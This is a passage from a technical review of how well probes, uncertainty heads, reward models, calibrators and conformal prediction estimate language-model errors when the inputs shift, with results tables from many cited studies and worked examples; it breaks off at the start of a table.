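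Maximum sequence probability stays at 0.57 because it isn't fitted to any training data. Of the 11 methods that Stacey and colleagues compared with it, only one ever beat it on unfamiliar short answers, a hybrid of sequence probability and a measure of distance from the training data. On Llama, the hybrid scored 0.59 after training on the mixture but −0.14 after training on a single question-answering dataset. On Gemma, the middle-layer probe scored lower than maximum sequence probability even in distribution, at 0.58 against 0.64, and fell to between 0.11 and 0.35 out of distribution.

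The losses do not grow steadily down the table. The middle-layer probe did better on short questions after training on three sets of summaries than after training on one set of medical questions, perhaps because the variety of the training data matters as well as its similarity to the test data. The averages also combine very different scores. The probe trained on medical questions scored 0.46 on TriviaQA but 0.03 on CoQA.

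Each main result comes from a single training run, so chance affects it too. When Stacey and colleagues repeated some of the runs with five random seeds, the middle-layer probe's PRR on SciQ after training on a different task had a standard deviation of 0.10. Averaging over three datasets halved the standard deviation. The gap between 0.63 and 0.32 is far too large to be noise, but the order of 0.26, 0.35 and 0.32 may be due to chance.

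### Long answers and the marks they get

On long answers, the middle-layer probe's PRR for Llama falls from 0.32 in distribution to 0.03, 0.07, 0.12 and 0.04 out of distribution. No method exceeds 0.12 outside its training distribution on either model. But maximum sequence probability is no better, at −0.01 on Llama and −0.10 on Gemma, and the other untrained methods that Stacey and colleagues tried averaged at most 0.10. The untrained baseline therefore has an advantage only on short answers. On long ones, only a probe trained on matching data works reasonably well in this comparison.

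Some of this collapse may come from how the answers were marked. Stacey and colleagues mostly used AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well an answer agrees factually with a reference. One of them checked it by choosing the better of two answers for 50 pairs per dataset. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), AlignScore's agreement with these choices was 0.84 on both TriviaQA and SciQ but only 0.32 on XSum, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.56. GPT-5, used as a judge, scored 0.52 on XSum. When GPT-5's marks replaced AlignScore's in the tests, the losses were smaller but still substantial. The middle-layer probe's results rose to between 0.08 and 0.14 on unfamiliar long answers and between 0.31 and 0.55 on short ones.

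The marks used in training matter even more. This table gives the PRR of Llama's middle-layer probe on PubMedQA for each combination of training and test marks.

| Marks in training | Marks in the test | Same dataset | Mixture | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
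| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

When GPT-5 marks the answers for both training and evaluation, the probe keeps two-thirds of its PRR on a different task. The same probe is useless when evaluated with AlignScore, even in distribution. The two marking methods evidently measure different things in long answers. For example, some PubMedQA answers are a bare yes or no, and AlignScore gives these low marks whether or not they are right. A probe can also learn a judge's biases along with the facts, so the last row may overstate how well it works. These figures cover only one dataset and one model. For short answers, changing the training marks made much less difference, although training on GPT-5's marks helped slightly on unfamiliar data, whether GPT-5 or AlignScore did the evaluation.

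In *Clustered Self-Assessment*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026) trained a probe without an answer key. They sampled several answers from a model, merged those with the same meaning and gave the model the resulting options as a multiple-choice question. They then trained the probe to predict the probability that the model gave to its original answer. On Qwen2.5-32B, this probe did about as well in distribution as one trained on right-or-wrong marks, and much better out of distribution. They measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the result, which reflects both ranking and calibration, so the improvement could be in either.

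### The information survives the move

Stacey and colleagues conclude that the losses occur because the relation between activations and correctness changes from one dataset to another. They rule out a lack of usable information in the activations, because linear probes still perform well when trained and tested on each dataset separately.

To illustrate this, they compressed Llama's middle-layer activations to two numbers, chosen to predict AlignScore on the training data. They then measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual scores on the test data. For TriviaQA, the correlation was 0.54 when the training data came from the same dataset, 0.26 with the mixture and 0.27 with a different task. For PubMedQA, the corresponding correlations were 0.35, −0.07 and −0.09. Yet on the training data itself, the correlation was 0.62 for the mixture used for PubMedQA and only 0.38 for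 PubMedQA's own training set. A good fit to the training data therefore didn't indicate that the predictions would hold on a different dataset.

This looks like a change of link, but it could also be underspecification, where some rule works on both datasets but the probe didn't learn it. Separate probes for each dataset could succeed in either case, so training a single probe on both and testing it on both would be more informative.

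In *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, Ha and Vo (2025) trained probes for Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B on two datasets at once and tested them on a third. In all 12 cases, the AUROC was within 0.04 of the result from training on the better of the two datasets alone. Pooling therefore didn't uncover a common rule, though two datasets may be too few. They cite earlier work in which training on a broader collection transferred fairly well.

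A probe is probably as closely connected to the model's training data as a validator can be, yet changing the error data is enough to make it fail. This doesn't refute the shared-data condition, which says that similar data is necessary, not that it is sufficient. It does mean that a validator with access to what the model learned still needs error data that resembles the new inputs.

### Design choices that show up only on unfamiliar inputs

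Stacey and colleagues then varied one part of the probe at a time, using a smaller suite of SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA. The choice of layer had a large effect. Averaged over six models, the middle layer's PRR fell from 0.59 in distribution to 0.20 after training on a different task, while the last layer's fell from 0.55 to 0.05. Very early layers also transferred poorly. The middle layer was not always the best. For Qwen-2.5-3B, it scored 0.03 on the different-task test, while a layer eight places later scored 0.20.

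A probe must also combine the activations for many tokens into one input. Averaging over all the tokens in the answer gave 0.59 in distribution, and using only the last token gave 0.57. Both gave 0.27 with the mixture, but after training on a different task, averaging gave 0.20 and the last token gave 0.08. A developer who tested only on familiar or mildly unfamiliar data would have had little reason to prefer averaging.

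The probe's architecture mattered less. After training on a different task, the two-layer attention-based probe averaged 0.13 over Llama and Gemma when given middle-layer activations instead of its usual input, while the simpler middle-layer probe scored 0.25. A purely linear probe scored 0.26 when trained by gradient descent but only 0.05 when fitted with the exact least-squares solution. Regularization raised the least-squares score to 0.11 or 0.16, depending on the method, which suggests that the exact solution had fitted chance patterns in the training data.

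Adding more training examples of the same kind did not solve the problem. On the different-task test, the middle-layer probe on Llama scored 0.30 with the original amount of training data, 0.17 with twice as much, and 0.32 with four times as much. One would expect this result from underspecification.

### Giving the probe less to learn from

An average of middle-layer activations still contains thousands of numbers, many of which reflect the question's topic or format. Several groups have tried to improve transfer by giving the probe a few numbers that should mean the same thing on every dataset.

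Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, start from the assumption that a model's uncertainty shows in how much its activations vary from layer to layer. Their "internal variance" consists of three numbers for each token. One is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Another measures the overall volume over which the layers' activations spread. The third, circular variance, measures how far they point in different directions:

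c = 1 − ‖average over layers of ĥ‖

Here ĥ is a layer's activation vector scaled to length 1. If all the vectors point the same way, their average also has length 1 and c is 0. Two vectors at right angles have an average of length 0.71, so c is 0.29.

Srey and colleagues trained probes for Ministral-8B on one of seven question-answering datasets and tested them on the others. With full activations as input, the average AUROC fell by 0.217, to 0.494, which is no better than guessing. With internal variance, it fell by 0.122, to 0.606. Using both was better than internal variance alone in distribution but worse out of distribution, at 0.587. They attribute this to the large number of activations, which makes it easier for a probe to overfit to one task. The average also understates the loss for probes that worked well in distribution. The probe with full activations lost 0.433 on TriviaQA but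 only 0.026 on MMLU, where its AUROC had already been close to 0.5.

The same researchers then compared 19 kinds of input in a broader study, *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They used linear probes and seven datasets of short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. They distinguished between moving to another dataset of the same question type and moving to a different type. These are the AUROCs for Qwen-3-8B.

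| Input to the probe | New dataset, same group | New group |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio (share of attention on the prompt) | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Activations averaged over tokens and layers | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Attention to recent tokens | 0.774 | 0.530 |
| Internal variance | 0.760 | 0.746 |

The lookback ratio is the best of the 19 inputs within a group but close to guessing outside it. Internal variance is worse than several others within a group but loses almost nothing when the format changes. On Gemma-3-12B, activations and attention again lost much of their advantage, but the individual inputs ranked quite differently, so no input is reliable for every model. More complex probes helped some weak inputs in distribution but generally made transfer worse.

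Using few inputs is also risky. The volume measure alone did better on new datasets than on familiar ones, which is unlikely to reflect real robustness. A linear probe with a single input learns only whether high values indicate right or wrong answers, and where to set the threshold. If it gets the direction wrong, an AUROC of 0.70 becomes 0.30. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey and colleagues found that probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same test answers in nearly opposite orders, and they warn against taking the apparent gains at face value.

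Ha and Vo kept the activations and added four or five numbers derived from the model's output probabilities, such as their entropy. They tested transfer between factual questions, reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning, and the added numbers raised accuracy in 33 of 36 cases. Some gains were large. A Llama2-7B probe trained on TriviaQA rose from 59.6% to 70.9% on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, matching a probe trained on SQuAD itself without the added numbers. Transfer to and from commonsense reasoning stayed poor. In one such case, the added numbers corrected 473 decisions but introduced 443 new mistakes, so accuracy rose only from 51.6% to 53.1%.

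The extra numbers don't help when the probe gives them little weight. For Llama2-7B on SWAG, a commonsense dataset, the probe relied more on individual activations, presumably because these predicted errors well in the training data. Keeping only the 300 activations most closely correlated with correctness often gave the extra numbers more influence, but not consistently. The main comparison is between activations with and without the extra numbers, so it doesn't test the extra numbers alone. They might have done as well or better without the activations, since untrained probability scores did so well for Stacey and colleagues on short answers.

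### The case that probes do transfer

*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest counterevidence. It adds a small transformer, called an "uncertainty head", to a language model without changing the model's own weights. The head uses attention to the last few tokens and the highest token probabilities to score each factual claim in a long answer separately. In the paper's example, a model writes that Madonna won 20 Grammy Awards and a Golden Globe. The head gives the false claim about the Grammys a 0.91 probability of being a hallucination and the claim about the Golden Globe 0.31.

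The training data came from 3,300 requests for biographies. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and marked them, at a cost of about $100 per model. The tests covered biographies and seven other subjects, including cities, films and inventions, as well as biographies in Russian, Chinese and German. Shelmanov and colleagues report that the heads beat both untrained scores and other trained methods on familiar and unfamiliar subjects, and generalise strongly to languages absent from their training. They left out the model's hidden activations because these contain a lot of subject-specific information that a head could overfit to.

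Stacey and colleagues used the same design for their attention-based probes, which did so badly on a different task. Much of the disagreement comes from what each group changed between training and testing. Shelmanov and colleagues changed the subject or the language, but the model still answered an open request about something well known, and the head still scored single claims marked by the same procedure. In the ProbeDrift suite, a probe may be trained on chat summaries and tested on two-word trivia answers. The table in *From Signals to Transfer* fits both results, since attention to recent tokens transfers well to a new dataset of the same kind but hardly at all to a different kind.

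Stacey and colleagues also had the head score whole answers instead of individual claims, so that they could compare it with other methods and would not need claim-level marks. This change may matter little for two-word answers, on which the head reached 0.63 in distribution. But a 40-word summary can contain both true and false claims, and a single score has to cover all of them.

Stacey and colleagues surveyed earlier work on probes and found that no two papers used the same combination of unfamiliar datasets. About half the papers tested only one kind of shift, and nearly half left out a strong untrained baseline. Stacey and colleagues also observe that favourable results often came from synthetic test data, and they count the results for uncertainty heads among these. This classification is only partly fair, because language models proposed the subjects of the questions, but the model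 being judged wrote the answers, including the mistakes.

*From Signals to Transfer*, by Srey and colleagues, provides a partial check in a similar setting. They took subjects from the uncertainty-heads paper, had three models write about them, and scored the individual claims with simpler, linear probes. Some probes were trained on 256 claims from biographies and others on about 7,000 short benchmark answers. For each type of training data, the table gives the best average AUROC over eight sets of unfamiliar subjects.

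| Model | Trained on biographies | Trained on short answers | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.641 | 0.687 | 0.684 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.594 | 0.615 | 0.627 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.661 | 0.664 | 0.662 |

The probes trained on short answers still had some ability to recognise false claims in long texts, but they did no better than untrained scores. The standard errors are about 0.01, so the differences between the last two columns could be noise. Training on biographies gave no advantage either. One such probe, using Qwen's last-layer activations, had an AUROC of 0.782 on biographies and an average of 0.620 elsewhere. Part of that drop may be due to the marking, since the judge had reference material for the training biographies but not for the other subjects. The share of correct claims also rose from 33% in the training biographies to between 67% and 89% elsewhere.

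This makes the uncertainty heads' advantage over untrained scores look less certain, although it is not a replication, since the heads had far more training data and a more powerful design. The original comparison also used the area under the precision-recall curve, where the expected score from guessing equals the share of false claims. That share varies by subject, so a lower score on a new subject doesn't necessarily mean a worse validator.

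The choice of test does not explain all the differences in scores. After training on the mixture, which included several question-answering datasets, the one-layer attention-based probe scored only 0.17 on Llama's short answers, against 0.46 for the middle-layer probe. On Gemma the two scored almost the same, at 0.34 and 0.35. Stacey and colleagues trace part of the shortfall on Llama to SciQ but do not identify a cause. Transfer can also depend on direction. In Ha and Vo's experiments with Llama2-7B, the extra numbers helped a probe trained on SWAG and tested on RACE, a reading-comprehension exam, but hurt one trained on RACE and tested on SWAG. They know of a similar pattern in earlier work but no explanation for it.

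Even the same kind of input can give very different results. Internal variance had an AUROC of 0.746 on new question formats in one study by Srey and colleagues and 0.606 on new datasets in the other. The studies used different judged models, datasets, marks and probes, so we can't tell which of these accounts for the gap. A more direct test for the uncertainty heads would be to train one on claims from biographies, as Shelmanov and colleagues did, and have it score individual claims in summaries of news articles. That would change the task but keep the unit of scoring the same.

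## How a failing validator's confidence misleads

Computing an AUROC or a PRR requires answers already marked right or wrong, so the people who rely on a validator rarely see either. They see a score beside each answer, or they set a cut-off and let a program accept everything above it. What they notice when the validator fails depends on how its scores go wrong. In the invented cases below, a model gives 100 answers, 70 of them right, and a program accepts every answer that scores above 0.80.

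| Failure | Score of right answers | Score of wrong answers | What the program accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high everywhere | 0.95 | 0.95 | All 100 answers, 30 of them wrong |
| Bunched near the middle | 0.50 | 0.50 | Nothing |
| Reversed | 0.40 | 0.90 | Only the 30 wrong answers |
| Right order, wrong probabilities | 0.30 | 0.10 | Nothing |

Real validators can fail in more than one way at once. Someone who sees only that the program accepts nothing can't tell whether the scores are bunched or are well ordered but too low. Lowering the cut-off to 0.20 would recover the 70 right answers in the last case, but no cut-off would help with the bunched scores.

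### Too high everywhere

*Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained validators to predict from the question alone whether a Qwen2.5 model would answer correctly. All the error data came from mathematics problems, but the tests also included programming tasks and factual questions. For the smallest of three models, with 1.5 billion parameters, a probe had an expected calibration error of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.46 on factual questions. The model got only 20% of the factual questions right, so scores that were too low can account for at most 0.20 of the 0.46, and scores that were too high must account for the rest. If every score was too high, the average score was about 0.66. Here a change of subject was enough to make the validator overconfident, though a validator can also be overconfident because it has learned the same mistakes as the model.

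Reward models show a milder version. A reward model gives each of two responses to a prompt a number, r, and the estimated chance that people prefer response A is

P(A preferred) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Rewards of 2 and 1, for example, give a probability of 0.73. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model on pairs of English summaries similar to those in its training data. They then machine-translated the texts to be summarised (the prompts), the summaries (the responses) or both into French, Spanish and German.

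| Prompt | Response | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 0.145 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 0.108 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 0.200 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 0.198 |

Unfamiliar responses did far more harm than unfamiliar prompts, possibly in part because both responses share a prompt. If an unfamiliar prompt moves both rewards by the same amount, the change cancels out in the formula.

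LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random to control the size of the change. When they altered a few words in the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident after changes that users are less likely to notice than heavy ones. When they altered many words, confidence fell as well, and calibration became better than on the original text. This better calibration doesn't help anyone choose a response, because confidence and accuracy are both low. LeVine and colleagues also doubt that the original human preferences still apply to such garbled text.

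### Bunched near the middle

Li, Wu and colleagues also trained external assessors, separate language models that predict from the question whether the judged model will succeed. They report that the assessors' scores tended to cluster around 0.5 and did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For the largest judged model, with 7 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.83 on mathematics but only 0.61 on factual questions and 0.55 on programming.

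Someone using such an assessor sees scores like 0.47, 0.52 and 0.55 whether the model is good at the task or not. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 77% of the programming tasks and answered 31% of the factual questions correctly. A constant score of 0.50 would be 0.27 too low for the programming tasks and 0.19 too high for the factual questions. A program with a high cut-off would reject every answer, which is safe but useless. With a cut-off near 0.5, acceptance would depend on differences of a few hundredths.

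One explanation is that training pushes a validator to score cases it cannot tell apart at their average success rate. That rate is about 0.5 for a model that solves about half of the training problems.

Bunching can be only part of the explanation. A validator that always gave 0.50 would have a Brier score of 0.25, because every prediction would be off by 0.5. On programming, the assessors' Brier scores were between 0.30 and 0.35, so some of their predictions must have been well away from 0.50 and on the wrong side of it.

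### Wrong answers that score higher

A reversed score is worse than no score, and some of Stacey and colleagues' probes have negative PRRs, which are a sign of reversal. *SECURE-AI* (Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of a reversed score with Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates uncertainty from the model itself rather than from a validator. The method runs an input through the network several times, switching off a different random set of units each time, and computes an uncertainty score from the outputs.

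Solkhan and colleagues estimated a cough detector's uncertainty from the disagreement between repeated runs. They tested the detector on recordings that volunteers had made on many different devices, often with speech or noise. Average uncertainty was lower for the detector's wrong decisions (0.451) than for its right ones (0.571). Keeping only the less uncertain half of the decisions cut accuracy from 78.2% to 60.4%, because about 96% of the discarded decisions were right. Solkhan and colleagues explain that the detector made many of its mistakes consistently, so repeated runs often agreed on a wrong answer. Keeping the half with the highest ordinary confidence, after recalibration, instead raised accuracy by more than 11 percentage points.

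Estimated uncertainty can also fall when a change in the inputs makes errors larger. Subramanian (2026), in *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation*, trained networks to forecast the forces under people's feet as they walked. In one test, Subramanian deleted half of each input and filled the gap with average values from the training data. One network's forecast error rose from 0.179 to 0.608, while its uncertainty, measured as the variance between dropout runs, fell from 0.0295 to 0.0136. Judged by that variance, the forecasts had become more reliable. The filling may explain the drop, since average values can make an input look more typical than a real recording. Even on complete recordings, the variance was a weak guide to large errors, with an AUROC of only 0.575.

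Other changes in the inputs do raise uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026), a model's epistemic uncertainty was 21% to 47% higher for patients from an outside study than for patients from the study it was trained on. Whether uncertainty rises or falls therefore has to be checked for each kind of change.

### The right order, the wrong probabilities

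For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probe of Li, Wu and colleagues ranked programming tasks about as well as mathematics problems, with AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.62 respectively, but its ECE rose from 0.10 on mathematics to 0.27 on programming. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe still ranked programming tasks better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.62, but its ECE reached 0.71. The model solved 77% of those tasks, so the probe must have greatly underestimated the model's chances of success, giving about 6% on average if all its errors were in that direction. A constant score of 0.06 would also produce the probe's Brier score of 0.68.

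A model can rank its likely errors very well and still give inaccurate probabilities. *Confidence is Not Reliability* (2026) tested networks that mark tumours in brain scans. One network's uncertainty separated wrongly labelled points from correctly labelled ones with an AUROC of about 0.98, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was as high as 0.23 because the network was right more often than its confidence implied.

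Errors in a validator's confidence score matter to anyone who treats the score as a probability. If 1,000 answers each have a score of 0.90, a company may expect 100 wrong answers and hire far too few reviewers, or far too many.

### Calibrators fitted on familiar data

A calibrator is the usual remedy for wrong probabilities, and it often works well on familiar data. *The segmentation ceiling* (2026) describes a network that estimates the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Each estimate comes with a range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time, but in tests only 74% of the ranges did. Widening all the ranges by one factor, fitted on separate validation cases, raised this to 93% and left their ranking by width unchanged.

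Temperature scaling corrects a validator's confidence by dividing its log-odds by a fixed number, but the right number for one source may be wrong for another. Suppose a validator gives a group of answers log-odds of 4, a score of 0.98, but only 88% of them are right. Dividing the log-odds by 2 lowers the score to 0.88 to match. If only 60% of the answers with the same raw score are right in a new field, the divisor should be about 10, but the calibrator still divides by 2 and gives 0.88.

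Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured this effect on a large scale. They fitted temperature scaling on familiar data, then distorted two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. In Criteo, a record of clicks on online advertisements, they replaced a growing share of the entries with random ones. The table gives the ECE on the distorted data. A quarter of the distorted versions had an ECE at or above the upper quartile.

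| Data | Median, uncalibrated | Median, calibrated | Upper quartile, uncalibrated | Upper quartile, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.180 |
| ImageNet | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.164 | 0.129 |
| Criteo | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.149 |

On images, the calibrator still helped, but it left large errors when the distortion was severe. On Criteo, it made calibration slightly worse. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that better calibration on familiar data does not usually carry over to shifted data.

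Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift*, are more positive about recalibration. They estimated blood pressure from an optical pulse sensor, fitted calibrators on 45 patients from the same source as the training data, and also tested them on four outside datasets. Temperature scaling was among the methods that helped most consistently, and some uncertainty scores became useful only after recalibration. This is compatible with the earlier results, because a raw score can be so far off that even a correction fitted elsewhere improves it without making it accurate.

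### A cut-off kept after the inputs change

In this invented example, a company wants no more than 5% of the answers it accepts to be wrong. It grades 1,000 answers as right or wrong and groups them by the validator's score. Later, customers start asking about a new product, and the validator happens to give the next 1,000 answers the same spread of scores.

| Score | Answers in each batch | Wrong before | Wrong after |
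|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 400 | 8 | 80 |
| 0.80 to 0.89 | 200 | 22 | 70 |
| 0.70 to 0.79 | 150 | 45 | 60 |
| Below 0.70 | 250 | 150 | 140 |
| Total | 1,000 | 225 | 350 |

In the first batch, a cut-off of 0.80 accepts 600 answers, of which 30 (5%) are wrong. A cut-off of 0.70 would accept 750, of which 75 (10%) would be wrong, so the company chooses 0.80. In the second batch, the same cut-off again accepts 600 answers, but 150 (25%) of them are wrong, which is five times the target rate.

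The acceptance rate, P(V ≥ 0.80), depends only on the scores and is 60% in both batches, so it does not reveal the problem. The error rate among accepted answers, P(wrong | V ≥ 0.80), also depends on the marks, which the company no longer collects. Checking the rejected answers would not reveal the problem either. Reviewers would find 195 errors among the 400 rejected answers in the first batch and 200 among the 400 in the second. The other 120 of the 125 additional errors are among the accepted answers, which nobody checks.

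The acceptance rate can even rise as the system gets worse. If a program accepted forecasts with low dropout variance, it would tend to accept forecasts from Subramanian's half-empty recordings more often than those from the complete ones.

Hospitals face a similar problem with alerts. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside evaluation of a widely used model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. A hospital can count alerts as they happen, but to count missed cases it must check the patients without alerts.

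### Why a held-out test looks fine

If the company tested its cut-off on more marked answers from before the new product arrived, it would again find that about 5% of the accepted answers were wrong. With 600 accepted answers, chance would usually put the result between 3.3% and 6.7%, and with 60,000, between 4.8% and 5.2%. The larger test is more precise, but it still contains no questions about the new product. The same limit applies to AUROC, ECE and PRR, since each is also measured on answers from one source.

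Testing on held-out data reveals when a rule fits its development data too closely. Solkhan and colleagues tried rejecting sounds whose internal representations in the network were too far from those of correctly detected coughs. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are real coughs with the share of real coughs detected. With a cut-off tuned on one half of the recordings, the rule scored 82% on that half and 34% on the other. One possible reason is that the first half also supplied the reference coughs, which would make its distances unusually small.

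Even so, held-out cases can be more familiar than they seem. When Subramanian randomly divided short stretches of the same walking recordings between the training and test sets, one network's error was 0.123. The error rose to 0.139 when the stretches no longer overlapped, and to 0.196 when the test included only people absent from training. All three tests used held-out data, but only the last measured error on new people, and even those people came from the same database.

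### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns a score into a decision rule with a chosen error rate, even if the score is badly calibrated. Suppose the company wants to accept no more than 5% of wrong answers. It takes 99 wrong answers that the validator was not trained on, sorts them by score from lowest to highest, and then accepts only new answers that score above the 95th.

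If a new wrong answer comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, ignoring ties. Five of those places are above the cut-off, so the chance of accepting it is 5%. For n old cases and an error rate α, the cut-off is the kth-lowest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

The guarantee holds even for a useless validator. If the validator's scores were reversed, the program would still accept only 5% of wrong answers, but it would accept an even smaller share of right ones. The guarantee also differs from the company's earlier target, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. That share also depends on how often the model makes mistakes.

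Moulaeifard et al. and Fan et al. both note that the guarantee requires exchangeability. This means that every order of the old and new cases is equally probable, so the new one is no more likely to be at the top than any other. Questions about a new product can break this condition. If the validator gives wrong answers about the product unusually high scores, those scores no longer spread evenly over the 100 places. If 40% of the wrong answers score above the cut-off, the program accepts 40% of them, and the share could reach 100% because the 99 old scores no longer limit it.

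Conformal prediction may still be useful without its guarantee. In the blood-pressure study, it and temperature scaling were among the methods that helped most consistently. But without the guarantee, the chosen error rate may not hold on new data.

A change in the mix of subjects can by itself break the guarantee, because the 5% is an average over all wrong answers. Suppose 80% of the old wrong answers were about history and 20% about chemistry, and the program accepted 2% of the history ones and 17% of the chemistry ones, which averages to 5%. If users then ask only about chemistry, the program accepts 17% of wrong answers, even though the validator is no worse at either subject than before.

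## How one model can predict another model's mistakes

A probe often predicts a model's errors no better than an outside validator that sees only the text, even though the probe has access to what the model computed on the way to its answer. A model is also often not the best judge of its own answers. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned two large language models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to judge Llama's answers to MMLU questions. Llama reached an AUROC of 0.788 and Qwen reached 0.875, although Qwen had no access to Llama's activations and had learned about Llama only from a record of its graded answers.

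### Three sources of predictive ability

Some questions are hard for most models. If a validator has learned that models usually get questions about minor cyclists of the 1950s wrong, it can give a low score to any answer to such a question without information about the particular model that produced it.

The validator may also have learned the right answer during pretraining. If its pretraining data linked Zeus with Olympia, it can give a lower score to a model that answers "Corinth" to the question about Zeus.

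A record of a model's past errors shows where it is weak. If the model has answered 90% of geography questions correctly but only 40% of chemistry questions, an estimator should give its next chemistry answer a low confidence score, however convincing the answer sounds.

Shared difficulty can go a long way by itself. Suppose half the questions in a quiz are easy and half are hard, and each of two models answers 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones correctly. Apart from this, their results are independent. Each model is right 65% of the time, and both are right on 48.5% of the questions, so the correlation between their results is

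(0.485 − 0.65²) / (0.65 × 0.35) = 0.27

A validator that can only tell hard questions from easy ones would score the hard ones 0.40 and the easy ones 0.90. It would be perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.77 for either model.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for this effect in three real models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. Some probes used that model's own activations, and others used those of a different model that had processed the same question. On TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B's own activations did no better than the best activations from another model. Gemma-2-9B's own activations did better by 0.018 in AUROC, and Qwen-2.5-7B's did worse by 0.010. On mathematics, activations from other models did as well or slightly better.

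Ashuach and colleagues attribute this to agreement between the models, which were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since two independent models that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of questions. A small advantage for a model's own activations reappears on factual questions where the models disagree.

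The probe kept much of its predictive power on factual questions when the questions were reduced to their names and nouns. This suggests that a probe can judge difficulty largely from how familiar the things in a question are. The same reduction ruined prediction on GSM1K, a set of school arithmetic problems, where difficulty depends on how the parts of the problem fit together.

### Borrowing another model's confidence

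A surrogate has no record of the judged model's errors, so it can rely only on its own knowledge and on the two models finding the same questions hard. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) tested whether that was enough by using the probabilities of an open model, Llama 2 70B, as confidence scores for GPT-4's answers to 12 sets of multiple-choice questions. At the time, GPT-4 did not expose its own token probabilities, so users had to ask it for a confidence score.

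Their main measure, which they call AUC, averages the accuracy on the most confident 1% of answers, the most confident 2%, and so on up to all of them. Unlike AUROC, it rises with the model's accuracy as well as with the quality of the ranking. Random scores would give an AUC equal to the model's accuracy, a, and a perfect ranking would give a − a ln a. GPT-4's accuracy was 73.5%, so the useful range for its AUC is 73.5% to about 96%, compared with 50% to 100% for AUROC.

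| Confidence score for GPT-4's answers | AUC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by GPT-4 | 80.5% | 0.650 |
| Llama 2's probabilities | 82.1% | 0.657 |
| Stated, with Llama 2 breaking ties | 83.0% | 0.692 |
| Weighted average of stated and Llama 2 | 83.4% | 0.699 |
| Stated, combined over repeated samples | 82.8% | 0.719 |
| Repeated samples averaged with Llama 2 | 84.6% | 0.741 |

The best result, 84.6%, requires running Llama 2 and querying GPT-4 several times per question. Repeated sampling alone accounts for more than half of the improvement over 80.5%, and Llama 2 adds the remaining 1.8 points.

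Llama 2's probabilities help largely because GPT-4's stated confidence is coarse. GPT-4 used only eight different values across the 12 sets and gave 0.9 to half of its answers, while Llama 2's probabilities took 1,456 different values. Giving Llama 2 a weight of 0.1%, enough to order answers with the same stated confidence, produced 86% of the AUC gain from the best weighted average. Surrogate probabilities helped GPT-3.5 much more, raising its AUROC from 0.514, little better than guessing, to 0.708.

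To explain why the probabilities transfer, Shrivastava and colleagues compared two surrogates. GPT-4's right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.39 with those of Llama 2 70B and 0.19 with those of the smaller Llama 2 13B, and the 70B model was the better surrogate. They suggest that a hard question makes both models spread their probability over several options, so a surrogate's probabilities can indicate that a question is difficult even when the surrogate can't answer it. The results for Llama 2 13B fit this explanation, since it answered only 47.2% of the questions correctly, yet its probabilities were as good as or better than the stated confidence of every model they tested.

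This comparison covers only two surrogates, and Llama 2 70B is also more accurate than the 13B model. Its advantage could come from knowing more answers rather than from having difficulty with the same questions. The surrogate also did poorly on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Its AUROC there was about 0.54, compared with 0.665 for GPT-4's stated confidence, perhaps because Llama 2 had learned many of the same misconceptions.

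### Judging oneself brings no advantage

Xiao and colleagues tested self-knowledge more directly by having models predict each other's results as well as their own. The table gives the AUROC on MMLU for their two largest models, each fine-tuned for every task.

| Validator | Judged model | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
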